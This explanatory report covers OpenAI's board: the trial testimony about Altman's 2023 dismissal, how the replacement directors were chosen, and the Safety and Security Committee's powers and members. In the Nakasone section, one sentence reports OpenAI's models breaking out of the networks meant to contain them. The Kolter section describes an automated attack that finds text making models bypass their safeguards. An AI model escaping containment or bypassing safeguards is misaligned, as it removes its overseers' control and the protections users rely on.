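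Randall Jackson, a lawyer for Microsoft, tried to undermine Schizer by pointing out that he knew nothing about AI technology. Schizer answered that he did not need to in order to evaluate a nonprofit board's responsibilities. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, for a total of $300,000 or more by his own estimate, and he took his assumptions about the facts from Molo. His reply is still convincing up to a point. If an executive says that a committee has approved three features when it has approved one, the statement is false whatever the features do, so Toner and McCauley could recognise such a falsehood without being able to build a language model.

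But Schizer was describing what directors should do once they know that information is incomplete, and knowing the subject helps them notice that it is. OpenAI's superalignment team, which Sutskever led with the researcher Jan Leike, is an example. In July 2023 OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to date. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told The New Yorker that it received between one and two per cent, and one researcher said that most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI reserved better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes.

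A director from outside the field might have asked whether the team was getting its 20 per cent and accepted a yes. One who had trained large models would have known to ask what the 20 per cent was a share of, which chips the team was getting, and for how much of the time. The directors have not given the shortfall as a reason for dismissing Altman, and it may not yet have been obvious, because the team was only four months old. If it was obvious, Sutskever knew, since he had the expertise and helped lead the team, and the independent directors depended on him, as a fellow board member, to tell them.

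Even directors with the expertise to ask better questions would have needed truthful answers. McCauley testified that the board's task was to oversee the company beneath it and that "our primary way to do that was being called into question". She had been cautiously optimistic about OpenAI's structure when she joined, but it depended on the leadership keeping the board informed. By the end, she said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." Piedmont Exedra reports that she also described a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty. If that was true, a director who went past him to his subordinates could not be sure of getting reliable answers either.

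The directors made many of their discoveries by accident. Toner saw ChatGPT on social media, and McCauley heard about India on her way out of a meeting. D'Angelo was at a dinner when other founders and investors asked him how the OpenAI Startup Fund worked. He emailed the board to find out, and the directors learned from the replies that Altman owned it. Altman told the jury that he had held the position temporarily, because he was the only executive without OpenAI shares and anyone else would have faced adverse tax consequences. This is a reasonable explanation of why he owned the fund, but not of why the independent directors found out only after D'Angelo was asked about it at dinner.

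A safety researcher on the board would have improved its chances of catching safety problems. Someone such as Christiano or Cotra would have known what a thorough review looks like, and employees might have found them easier to approach with worries. They could have tested a model themselves and told their colleagues whether a result mattered. But they would still have depended on management to tell them that a launch was planned or that a partner had skipped a review. Even Sutskever, who worked at OpenAI and probably had more technical knowledge than any of the candidates, was mistaken about what he knew of GPT-4 Turbo.

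### Whether safety was the reason for the dismissal

The directors have consistently denied that a dangerous product led them to act. In December 2023, Toner said that the dismissal was about a lack of trust, not AI safety, as Robison reported. In 2024 she rejected the theory, popular during the crisis, that a technical breakthrough had frightened the board. WilmerHale also found that the cause was lost trust and not product safety, according to an OpenAI announcement covered by The Japan Times.

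McCauley's deposition makes the denial look less simple. A lawyer read her six incidents and asked whether each had contributed to the decision, and she agreed every time:

- Altman had delayed the appointment of an AI safety expert to the board.
- He had said that the DSB had approved all three GPT-4 enhancements.
- He had not disclosed the test in India.
- He had not told the board about ChatGPT before its release.
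- He had claimed that McCauley thought Toner should obviously leave the board.
- He had claimed that the legal department saw no need for a DSB review of GPT-4 Turbo.

Four of the six items concern safety reviews or safety expertise. She was answering "yes" to a lawyer's leading questions, so she did not choose the emphasis herself. But she qualified one answer, saying that the failure to add independent members and a safety expert had "exacerbated our concerns". The list also matches what Toner had been telling interviewers since 2024, long before either of them gave evidence.

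Both accounts can be right, because the directors treated the safety episodes as evidence about whether they could trust Altman. A bank's directors might similarly dismiss a chief executive for misreporting audits, even if they didn't think any money was missing. They would be acting on the dishonesty, which would matter so much to them on that subject because of what a bank does. McCauley testified that the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher", and a board that expects this has grounds to act on a false report, even about a harmless model.

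Taylor and Summers said in The Economist that WilmerHale's inquiry had found no AI safety concerns that warranted Altman's removal, according to Benzinga's *Larry Summers, Bret Taylor Defend Sam Altman As 'Highly Forthcoming'*. The published finding was about what had motivated the old directors, not whether a safety concern would have justified the dismissal. WilmerHale's public summary also did not certify that OpenAI's reviews were working properly. Some directors have since told The New Yorker that doubts about the inquiry could make another one necessary.

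If the directors fired Altman for a lack of candour, they needed less technical knowledge than their critics supposed. To show that he had misled people about GPT-4 Turbo, they needed proof of what he had said and what the lawyers had advised.

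## The replacement directors: who chose them and for what skills

On Tuesday 21 November 2023, while the old directors were still in office, Sam Altman texted Microsoft executives about who should replace them. Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott took part from the morning, and Nadella later added Brad Smith. Musk's lawyers filed the thread as evidence. The first public version left out the names of people who never got a seat. A fuller version emerged when Nadella testified on 11 May 2026, and GeekWire reported many of the missing names.

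### The names in the thread

Altman began the day with a plan for five directors. As GeekWire had reported in January 2026, Nadella asked whether these would still be Larry Summers, one other person and "you three", which presumably included Altman. Altman said Summers was settled and the other places were "still up in air". He asked about another candidate, and Nadella answered "No". Over the day the four men discussed at least 13 possible directors besides the eventual three. Some drew a clear reaction:

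| Candidate | Background | Reaction from Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Diane Greene | Former chief executive of Google Cloud | "Strong, strong no" from Scott; Nadella also objected |
| Bing Gordon | Games executive and venture capitalist; 14 years on Amazon's board | Scott suggested him; Nadella objected |
| Belinda Johnson | Former chief operating officer of Airbnb | Scott called her "great" |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | Nadella suggested her |
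| Ursula Burns | Former chief executive of Xerox | Nadella suggested her |
| Anne Sweeney | Former Disney television president; Netflix director | Smith called her "solid, thoughtful, calm" |
| Leslie Kilgore | Former marketing chief of Netflix | Smith praised her; Scott found her "very reasonable" |

Scott also listed Amy Rao, co-chair of Human Rights Watch, Emilie Choi of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, Julia Hartz of the ticketing company Eventbrite, and Ciporra Herman, a former finance chief of the San Francisco 49ers. His last two were Maynard Webb, who had run the call-centre company LiveOps, and Jeff Weiner, who had run LinkedIn. Scott joked that he could quit Microsoft for six months and do the job himself, and Nadella gave the idea a thumbs down.

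The executives drew largely on their own contacts. Scott had worked at LinkedIn, where Kilgore had been a director, and Desmond-Hellmann had run the foundation of Microsoft's co-founder. Almost everyone on the list had managed a large organisation or its money, and nobody had made a career in AI research or AI safety.

GeekWire reported that Nadella told the jury he had objected to Greene and Gordon because of their ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI. The objection was sensible for Microsoft. OpenAI's charity had its own reasons to worry about a director with links to Google or Amazon, but it also depended heavily on Microsoft, and a director who knew the alternatives might have been useful. Greene had worked closer to the AI industry than most of the others, but her knowledge of the business came with a conflict of interest, as Reid Hoffman's and Shivon Zilis's had earlier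 that year.

By evening the plan had shrunk to three directors: Bret Taylor as chairman, Summers, and Adam D'Angelo from the old board. Altman would return as chief executive without a board seat, and Taylor would handle the investigation into his dismissal.

Smith thought the proposal "too risky" and Summers smart but "so mercurial". "Your future would be decided by Larry," he warned Altman. D'Angelo had just voted to dismiss Altman, so if Taylor took Altman's side, Summers would have the deciding vote. Smith was assessing the risk to Altman's job, and he did not suggest that Summers lacked the skills to oversee an AI company.

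Altman replied that he would accept Summers "given my conversations with him" and the state of the talks. He added, "it's bullshit but i want to save this," and asked whether Microsoft could accept it. His complaint may have been about Summers, the loss of his own seat or the whole bargain. Whichever he meant, he was describing a board he would not have picked freely. Nadella asked whether he could call Summers that night, and Altman gave him the number.

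### What the old directors obtained

The thread records only one side of a negotiation that had begun on Saturday. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that Altman's side and the directors who had dismissed him disagreed about his future role and who would stay on the board. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet* adds that his team at first wanted every director to resign.

*Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse* (Chang, Ludlow and colleagues, 2023) reports that by Sunday 19 November the directors had agreed in principle to step down but were refusing to do so formally, and were vetting possible successors themselves. It also cites several people as saying that Taylor would be on the new board, so his selection was well advanced two days before Microsoft's executives started suggesting candidates to each other. The old board had talked to him about a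 seat before the dismissal, though Tasha McCauley had worried that he would defer to Altman.

According to Platformer, the directors held out until Tuesday and won three concessions: D'Angelo would stay, they would have a say in choosing the new members, and there would be an independent investigation. A source told Bloomberg that they wanted D'Angelo to stay partly because someone had to remember what had happened and why. CNBC's *Sam Altman's back. Here's who's on the new OpenAI board* mentions reports that he had played a major part in the talks.

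They also refused Altman a statement clearing him of wrongdoing. At one point he offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views when he lobbied to remove Helen Toner. Bloomberg's sources said the directors feared that an apology for one incident would make that incident look like their only reason for dismissing him.

The directors who fired Altman bargained better than they had prepared. They kept him and Greg Brockman off the board for the time being, even though almost the whole staff was threatening to leave, and secured an inquiry that his allies had no obvious reason to want. But they could have used Altman's apology, which would have given the public a specific example, in his own words, of the lack of candour they had alleged. They could have published their other examples alongside it.

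### How much of the choice was Microsoft's

Nadella testified that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had started the discussions and that the board could have ignored Nadella's own suggestions. The board was formally free to do so, since Microsoft had no vote. Taylor told the same jury that the outgoing board technically appointed the new one (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*).

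Toner agreed that the directors technically had a say, but she said Microsoft's offer to hire everyone made the staff's threat to leave far more credible, which gave Altman much more leverage. She said the offer also "changed the calculus" about how best to pursue the mission. Nadella's claim that he merely answered when asked is also hard to reconcile with the reporting from that weekend by Chang and colleagues, who described him as leading the talks between the factions.

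Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff told reporters that Nadella had confirmed personally vetting and approving the charity's new directors, and that Microsoft, a giant for-profit corporation, had essentially chosen them. The texts support his claim about the vetting. GeekWire calls Microsoft's role "a shadow veto". That description fits Greene and Gordon, although nobody has shown that either would otherwise have been appointed, but it doesn't fit Summers, who joined the board over Smith's objection.

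Microsoft did not pick the first three members of the new board. Taylor had been under discussion before the thread, the old directors had made D'Angelo's inclusion a condition, and both sides could tolerate Summers. Microsoft could not appoint directors, but it had influence because nobody wanted a board it would refuse to work with.

It is harder to tell whether Nadella influenced the choice of Desmond-Hellmann. He suggested her in November, and the new board elected her in March 2024. Any search firm would have noticed her qualifications, so his suggestion may have made no difference, but she is the only one of the 13 who got a seat.

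Microsoft also gained a non-voting observer seat, which let it attend board meetings. It later gave up the seat, The Information reported in *Microsoft and Apple Ditch OpenAI Board Observer Roles*.

### "The right sort of maturity"

At the trial, Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested had a safety background. Nadella answered that he had not thought safety was the problem. In GeekWire's transcription, he said he had wanted a board with "the right sort of maturity to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up". Luciano-Adams quotes him as saying he had proposed "mostly general business leaders".

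This was a reasonable diagnosis of the crisis. The old directors have denied that a dangerous product prompted the dismissal, and nobody had given Nadella a specific safety complaint. Microsoft seems to have seen the dispute as a quarrel among insiders. In a 19 November email that Internal Tech Emails published, Scott began his explanation of the events with Ilya Sutskever. The visible problems by then, such as the lack of a dependable interim chief executive and the failure to call the largest investor, were matters of board experience.

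It was less convincing as a way to choose directors who would serve for years. The charity's purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, and long after the staff had calmed down, its board would still have to judge whether management was handling dangerous technology responsibly. Several of the old directors' complaints also concerned false or missing reports about safety reviews, so a new board needed at least one person who would think to ask for the documents.

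"Maturity" here could mean the competence to dismiss a chief executive properly, by investigating first and preparing an explanation, or it could mean a reluctance to dismiss him at all. The old directors could have used more of that competence, but a very reluctant board would have kept Altman whatever he had told them. Microsoft had just spent a weekend trying to protect its investment, and it stood to benefit from either kind of maturity. It isn't clear from Nadella's answer which he meant, and he may not have distinguished between them.

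### Taylor and Summers

Taylor had been co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce and, before that, chief technology officer of Facebook, a post D'Angelo had also held. His most relevant experience was as chairman of Twitter in 2022, when Elon Musk agreed to buy the company and then tried to withdraw. According to Fortune (2025), Taylor, rather than Twitter's chief executive, dealt directly with Musk during the court battle and spoke for the company in public. While Musk posted constantly, Taylor made a few calm statements rebutting Musk's claims about spam accounts and insisting that Twitter would win. Musk eventually returned to his original offer.

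The old OpenAI board had also made few statements, but it had never answered the question everyone was asking. Taylor's record suggests that a board can say little and still hold its position if its statements address the dispute. Taylor had been a director of Axon, which makes the Taser. Axon's chief executive told Bloomberg in 2022 that Taylor was the one who would say "let's pause for a second" and take the emotion out of a discussion. A director like that would have been valuable on the Thursday before Altman's dismissal.

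Twitter's directors, however, owed their duty to shareholders, and holding Musk to his price served those shareholders well. At OpenAI, the interests of investors can diverge from the charitable mission, and Taylor's time at Twitter doesn't show what he would do in that case.

In February 2025 he faced Musk again, when Toberoff (2025) sent OpenAI's directors a letter of intent on behalf of a group of investors that included Musk's company X.AI. The bid failed. The chairman had already held Musk to one purchase, so probably few people were better prepared to deal with the bid.

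Summers, by contrast, is an economist who had been US Treasury secretary under Bill Clinton and president of Harvard. He had also publicly discussed how AI would affect work, and Confino (2023), in *Larry Summers … just joined OpenAI's board*, noted his growing belief that it threatened educated professionals. That interest is relevant to a charity whose purpose is to spread AI's benefits, but it doesn't help in judging whether a particular model is safe to release. He understood government better than anyone on the November 2023 board, which Will Hurd had already left.

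### The later generalists

OpenAI named three more directors on 8 March 2024, when it announced the end of the WilmerHale review. By OpenAI's account, all three had made their careers in large organisations. Sue Desmond-Hellmann had run the Gates Foundation, sat on the board of the drug company Pfizer and belonged to the US president's council of advisers on science and technology. Nicole Seligman had been Sony's global general counsel and president of Sony Entertainment, and was a director of three other companies. Fidji Simo was chief executive and chair of the grocery delivery company Instacart, and a director of Shopify. According to *Фіджі Сімо залишає посаду №2 в OpenAI* (Сизов, 2026), she had earlier spent over ten years at Facebook's parent company, where she ran the Facebook app.

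Adebayo Ogunlesi, chairman of the investment firm Global Infrastructure Partners, had joined the board by February 2025, when Toberoff addressed his letter to ten directors. Choosing a director who finances infrastructure is understandable because OpenAI needs a great deal of electricity and many data centres, but it is an odd choice for anyone concerned mainly with the mission.

The table has the same columns as the old board's, and a blank again means only that these career accounts contain nothing under that heading.

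| Director | Senior corporate or board experience | Law or crisis management | Technical expertise | Safety or policy expertise | Public communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Co-chief executive of Salesforce; chairman of Twitter; Axon director | Led Twitter's board through the dispute with Musk | Technology chief at Facebook | | Spoke for Twitter during the dispute |
| Larry Summers | President of Harvard | | | Treasury secretary; views on AI and work | Public commentary on the economy and AI |
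| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Gates Foundation chief executive; Pfizer director | | | Presidential science and technology council | |
| Nicole Seligman | President of Sony Entertainment; director of three other companies | Global general counsel of Sony | | | |
| Fidji Simo | Instacart chief executive and chair; Shopify director | | | | |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Chairman of Global Infrastructure Partners | | | | |

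The board quickly filled its gaps in corporate experience. No director in November 2023 was listed as having expertise in law or crisis management. By March 2024 the board included Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel, and a chairman who had been involved in one of the most public corporate fights of the decade. A director with Seligman's training would probably have asked who had checked the claims in Sutskever's memo. Several of the new directors had managed thousands of people or answered to regulators. The new chairman also came from outside the company, which removed the awkwardness of hiding a vote from the board's own chair.

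The board also lost Toner's and McCauley's knowledge of AI policy and Sutskever's experience of building models and trying to control them. D'Angelo and Taylor had both run software engineering at Facebook, but neither had a documented record of training large models. The old board had wanted an AI safety expert, and for several months the new one had even less safety expertise. The later appointments of the AI researcher Zico Kolter and the retired general Paul Nakasone were meant to address this.

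### Campbell's comparison

Rosie Campbell, who was working at OpenAI when the board changed, told the jury she had been concerned because the new members did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as the ones they replaced, Piedmont Exedra reports. She was not a neutral observer, since Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness and she had left OpenAI after it dissolved her team. But the directors' careers support her comparison. In the same report's account, the cross-examination did not challenge that comparison and dealt instead with OpenAI's need for computing power.

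She spoke of two independent directors who resigned, evidently Toner and McCauley. Both understood the policy debate about AI risk, but neither could examine a model herself. The board lost its best technical judge of safety when Sutskever left.

Desmond-Hellmann's background partly answers Campbell. A director of a drug company knows that a product needs evidence of safety before it goes on sale, and that someone outside the sales department has to examine that evidence. This knowledge would have been useful when Altman reported that three GPT-4 features had passed review. It applies only partly to AI, though, because AI developers have no equivalent of drug makers' settled methods for clinical trials.

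Campbell also described how OpenAI closed two of its safety teams, including her own. Kolter, a safety specialist, had already joined the board when she learned at the end of 2024 that her team would close, so a lack of safety specialists on the board doesn't explain that closure.

### The case for generalists

OpenAI justified the March appointments by citing the new directors' experience of "leading global organizations and navigating complex regulatory environments". The events of November 2023 give some support to this reasoning, because the old board failed to investigate properly, win the support of its largest partner or keep that of its staff. People who have run big organisations have usually had to do all of these things, and the governance specialists who criticised the old board had asked for directors with that experience.

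The new board also addressed some of the old one's problems. It adopted governance guidelines, strengthened the conflict-of-interest policy, created new committees and set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. The old board had struggled to protect its sources. A hotline doesn't fully solve this, since a detailed complaint can identify its author, but it gives a board a record other than one director's private memo.

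Emmett Shear, the last interim chief executive, called Altman's return "the pathway that maximized safety alongside doing right by all stakeholders" (Fortune, 2023). Shear had a point, because the likely alternative was a mass move of employees to Microsoft. On this view, a director can contribute to safety by holding the company together, even without knowing how to test a model.

Even sympathetic specialists thought the first three directors were not enough. *3 problems with the new OpenAI board* (MacLellan, 2023) reports the views of two. Greg Lau, who advises boards for the recruitment firm RSR Partners, expected Taylor and Summers to "bring a sense of order" but wanted the board to add directors with more AI expertise. Patricia Lenkov, the founder of another search firm, asked for legal and cybersecurity knowledge, more governance experience and views from other parts of the world. Seligman's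 appointment within four months added the legal knowledge.

In *The People OpenAI Should Consider for Its New Board*, the entrepreneur Tom Chavez proposed a more adventurous board, with experts in data ethics, neuroscience and the philosophy of mind, a political strategist, and a computer scientist who had worked across disciplines. Such a board would have asked interesting questions about OpenAI's technology, but it would also have repeated the old board's main weakness. Apart from the strategist, its members probably wouldn't have known how to respond when 700 employees threatened to resign.

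The new board could appoint up to six more people, according to Platformer, so it had room for both executives and a safety researcher. It added three executives first, in March 2024, which reflects what the people rebuilding the board thought most urgent.

### An all-male board

The first three directors were all men. The two women on the old board had left, while D'Angelo, who had voted with them, remained. VentureBeat reported that Elissa Fink, a director of several technology companies, was "genuinely surprised" by the board's composition, and that Kay Firth-Butterfield, the World Economic Forum's first head of AI, wanted a board that represented society, including people from outside the United States. Altman said that the three would build "a board of diverse perspectives".

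This criticism about the directors' sex is separate from the complaint that the board lacked safety knowledge. The two overlapped because the departing women were also the directors who had worked on AI policy. The departing directors had themselves asked for D'Angelo to stay, so there was a recorded reason for keeping him that was unrelated to his sex.

Ten of the 13 candidates discussed in the text thread were women. Altman and Microsoft's executives apparently expected to fill further seats with women, but the plan for five directors shrank to three, all of them men. This makes indifference a less likely explanation, though they had plenty of women's names and put all of them off until later. Fortune (2024) noted that the three directors added in March 2024 were all women. By May 2026, two of the eight directors were women.

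### Independence from Altman

Confino wrote on the day of Altman's return that Altman had "secured a more favorable board", which was obviously true compared with the board that had dismissed him. On paper, however, the new board was more independent of management. Three of the six directors in November 2023 worked for OpenAI, while after March 2024 Altman was the only employee on a board of seven.

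The doubts concern how the others were chosen. Altman helped choose the people who would supervise the inquiry into his conduct, and he talked to Summers before accepting him. The new directors also knew what had happened to their predecessors, so any of them who considered dismissing Altman would have to expect another revolt. Experience running companies would not remove that risk, though it might help them manage a revolt or discourage them from dismissing him.

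Some of the outside advice also worked against the inquiry's independence. In November 2023, before the inquiry started, Lenkov told MacLellan that the board had to communicate its "unequivocal support for Sam Altman" so that employees could get back to work. A board that declares its full support before an inquiry has largely told its investigators what it hopes they will find. When the inquiry ended, the directors unanimously backed Altman and returned him to the board, and Taylor and Summers later defended him in The Economist. They may have been right on the evidence, but outsiders can't check because there is no written report.

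Some evidence suggests that Altman did not simply choose his own supervisors. He accepted Summers reluctantly and spent more than three months without a board seat, and Smith thought the arrangement endangered him. However, the old directors had secured most of these checks on him, and he had regained his seat by March.

Outside business interests also remained. Taylor co-founded Sierra, which sells AI customer service agents to companies, so he faces some of the same questions that D'Angelo faced over Poe. Toberoff complained to Luciano-Adams and other reporters that almost the same people now sit on the boards of the charity and the company. Courthouse News confirms that all eight directors except Kolter sit on both, which means they have to supervise a business they also help to run.

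### Simo and Summers leave

Simo's career at OpenAI best illustrates the doubts about the directors' independence. In May 2025 she went from supervising Altman as a director to reporting directly to him as the company's chief executive of applications, and executives such as Brad Lightcap began reporting to her, according to Сизов. Nothing suggests that she had been lenient with Altman beforehand, and her experience running consumer products was a good reason to hire her. But a director who might want a senior job from the chief executive has an incentive to stay on good terms with him, and companies usually worry about this, with good reason.

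Fidji Simo had left the board by May 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI's number two job* that in July, after a medical leave for a chronic illness, she gave up her full-time post and became a part-time adviser. Her illness has no bearing on whether the board chose her well.

Summers resigned on 19 November 2025, almost exactly two years after his appointment. *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties* (Metz, 2025, Bloomberg) reported that he left as part of a wider withdrawal from public roles, after US lawmakers released his emails with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Two days before resigning, he said he was "deeply ashamed" of the relationship. The other directors thanked him for "the perspective he brought to the Board" (Hutchinson, 2025, *Larry Summers resigns from OpenAI board in wake of Epstein email revelations*).

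Summers's resignation doesn't prove that Smith was right to call him risky. Smith was worried about how an unpredictable man might vote on Altman's future, and he mentioned nothing like the problem that led to the resignation. The resignation is relevant to how well OpenAI vetted Summers, whom it chose in the middle of a crisis, although a slower search might also have missed the private emails. It isn't evidence of whether he understood the company or its technology.

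The two departures changed the board's mix of skills. Summers was the only director who had held cabinet office, and Simo was the only one with recent experience running a consumer internet business of Instacart's size. OpenAI had filled neither seat by May 2026.

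## Zico Kolter and the Safety and Security Committee: expertise, powers and record

When OpenAI's new board formed a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024, none of the board's directors had a documented record of training or testing large AI models. Two people with such a record, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just left the company. They had led its research on controlling superintelligent AI, and Leike accused OpenAI of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products", as Morris (2024) recounts in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*. By the end of September 2026, the committee had gained the power to stop a release and had added a professor of machine learning, a retired general and a researcher whom the 2023 board had considered but never appointed.

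### From advice to a power of delay

| Date | Directors on the committee | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Bret Taylor (chair), Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman | Can make recommendations to the full board |
| June 2024 | Paul Nakasone joins | No change |
| August 2024 | Zico Kolter joins | No change |
| September 2024 | Kolter becomes chair; Altman and Taylor leave | Can delay a release, "along with the full board" |
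| October 2025 | Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman | Can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds permit it |
| September 2026 | Paul Christiano joins | No announced change |

The first committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety processes (OpenAI, 2024). Altman, the chief executive, was one of the four directors on it, so he was helping to assess his own management and would then vote on the findings as a member of the full board.

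The directors relied on five employees for technical knowledge: the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. They knew the models far better than any director, but they worked for the company whose processes they were reviewing. Two of them, Jakub Pachocki and Aleksander Madry, had resigned within hours of Altman's dismissal in November 2023. The new board therefore shared one of the old board's problems, because it still depended on management for technical expertise. OpenAI also promised to consult outsiders, including the former cybersecurity officials Rob Joyce and John Carlin.

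The appointments of Nakasone and Kolter changed who could question management, but not the committee's power to act on the answers. Nakasone brought knowledge of security. Kolter could judge technical evidence and did not work for OpenAI, as Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley had wanted of a director in 2023.

The committee's power changed in September 2024, when it finished its review. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent oversight committee under Kolter. OpenAI no longer listed the five employees as members. OpenAI's leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests for each major release, the safety and security teams would meet with it regularly, and it would receive reports on how models behaved after launch. The committee could delay a release until OpenAI dealt with its concerns.

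It is unclear whether the four members could delay a release alone. According to the September 2024 announcement, they held this power "along with the full board", which Altman had rejoined in March. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) described the committee's power to delay releases without mentioning the full board, but this may only have been shorthand. The directors had granted the committee its authority in a written resolution dated 15 September 2024, the day before the announcement. The campaigners at Not For Private Gain (2026) have asked OpenAI to publish the resolution, which could settle the question.

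By then the committee had reviewed one model, o1, which was trained to reason at length before answering. It looked at OpenAI's criteria for launching the model and at the results of the safety tests. OpenAI reported no changes to the launch as a result.

### What Kolter's research prepares him to judge

Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, where he had worked for 12 years when he joined the board. He has a doctorate from Stanford and did postdoctoral research at MIT, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon’s Kolter Joins OpenAI Board of Directors, Safety and Security Committee*. He knew OpenAI's founders well enough to attend its launch party in 2015, as O'Brien (2025) reports in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*.

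Much of Kolter's research concerns robustness, a model's ability to keep working properly when someone is trying to make it fail. An attacker can sometimes make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing it so slightly that a person would not notice. Researchers can look for such changes by trial and error, but they can never try them all. Kolter's group developed some of the first methods for proving that a classifier is robust. In the usual definition, a classifier *f* is robust at an input *x* if *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *f*(*x*) for every change *δ* no larger than a chosen limit *ε*. A proof of this covers every change within the limit, including those nobody has thought of, but not larger changes.

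It is hard to give a chatbot the same kind of guarantee, because dangerous requests are not small variations on a harmless one. In 2023 Kolter's team built an attack on language models, a program that automatically searches for text that will make a model bypass its safeguards. OpenAI (2024) noted this work when it appointed him.

This background prepares Kolter well to question a company's claim that its safeguards work. He would know to ask how long testers tried to break them, whether they adapted their attacks to the defence, and how often they succeeded. If an outside tester warned about a model, as Nathan Labenz did in 2022, Kolter could repeat the experiments himself or tell staff which ones to run.

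His research prepares him less directly to judge a model's alignment, that is, whether it has learned to pursue something its developers did not intend. OpenAI lists alignment among his fields, but the achievements it cites are mostly about robustness. Kolter told O'Brien that the committee's concerns also included stolen models, biological weapons and the effect of chatbots on people's mental health. A computer scientist needs help from specialists on the last two. His published career also includes nothing like investigating a chief executive or managing a large investor, so on those matters the committee would have to depend on members such as Seligman, a former general counsel.

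### Kolter's outside roles

When Kolter joined the board, he was also chief expert at Bosch, the engineering company, and chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, an AI safety and security startup. He had previously been chief data scientist at C3.ai, a business software company.

Kolter's role advising the startup Gray Swan is the most likely source of a conflict of interest. If Gray Swan tested models for OpenAI, he would be judging evidence from a business he advised. It could also gain customers if he demanded more outside testing. That would give him an incentive to be cautious, whereas most directors' business interests discourage caution. But a supplier also has reasons not to annoy a large customer. OpenAI disclosed the role in its announcement but didn't explain how Kolter would handle a conflict.

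OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires "robust" conflict-of-interest policies across the organisation. Not For Private Gain says that OpenAI has not published the details. The agreement also bars independent directors from having any relationship that could compromise their judgement. This stricter test applies only to the board of the company, OpenAI Group PBC, so it does not cover Kolter, who sits only on the charity's board.

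Not For Private Gain counted six of the charity's ten directors in September 2026 as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. It included D'Angelo, the only committee member among the six, because his company Quora is a major OpenAI customer. It did not include Kolter, which seems lenient if he still advised Gray Swan.

### Nakasone and Christiano

Nakasone, a retired US Army general, commanded US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks. He would know how foreign governments steal secrets and how to protect a network from them. This expertise was relevant in 2024, when OpenAI was worried about thieves copying its models, and became more relevant in 2026, when OpenAI's own models began breaking out of the networks meant to contain them. He has no comparable background in how training shapes a model's behaviour.

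Not For Private Gain lists no commercial conflict for Nakasone, but it asks whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, which Fortune reported in February 2026. Nakasone's career would help him understand such a contract, but some people will doubt that a former general can judge it impartially. Like D'Angelo and Seligman, he sits on the board of OpenAI Group PBC.

Christiano joined in September 2026 and brought expertise in alignment, which was harder to find in Kolter's record. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the second scores highly. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research organisation. He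 knows how OpenAI does research, although his inside knowledge is five years old. He was also one of the four safety specialists the board considered in 2023, about three years before OpenAI appointed him.

Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that Christiano was joining the boards of both the charity and the company. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, instead says that he is a director of the Foundation and a member of its safety committee, but only a non-voting observer on the board of the company, OpenAI Group PBC.

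Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced models, including for risks to national security. The Foundation says that as an adviser he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal from evaluations matters most to OpenAI's competitors, because he could otherwise have tested their unreleased models for the government while also attending OpenAI board meetings.

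The recusal applies to his government work, so he can still vote on OpenAI's releases. Most of the loss falls on the government, because his work there had been evaluating models. It is less clear whether the recusal covers advice on standards that would affect the whole industry. The Foundation also did not say in its announcement whether he still owns OpenAI shares from his years as an employee.

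### The agreements with California and Delaware

For its October 2025 restructuring, OpenAI wanted assurances from the attorneys general of California and Delaware that they would not object. Both supervise charities, and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, legally represents the people a charity is meant to benefit. For OpenAI that means "all of humanity", as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) points out. In return for their consent, OpenAI made several commitments about the committee:

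- It remains a committee of the Foundation and oversees safety and security in "model development and deployment" throughout OpenAI.
- It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the model falls below the risk level at which OpenAI's own rules would stop it.
- Its chair sits on the Foundation's board and not on the company's. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives everything that the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they receive about safety and security.
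- When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security.

The contract may be the most important of these, because the managers who launch models work for the company and without the contract could argue that another organisation's committee had no authority over them. Under the California agreement, the approval right should be "consistent with current practice", but the public cannot check what that practice is. The attorney general receives a copy of the contract, but OpenAI has not published it.

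Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The bigger change was that someone outside OpenAI could now enforce them. The directors, who could previously have voted to weaken the committee without telling anyone, must now notify California's attorney general before any material change to its authority. A San Francisco court would hear any dispute about the agreement.

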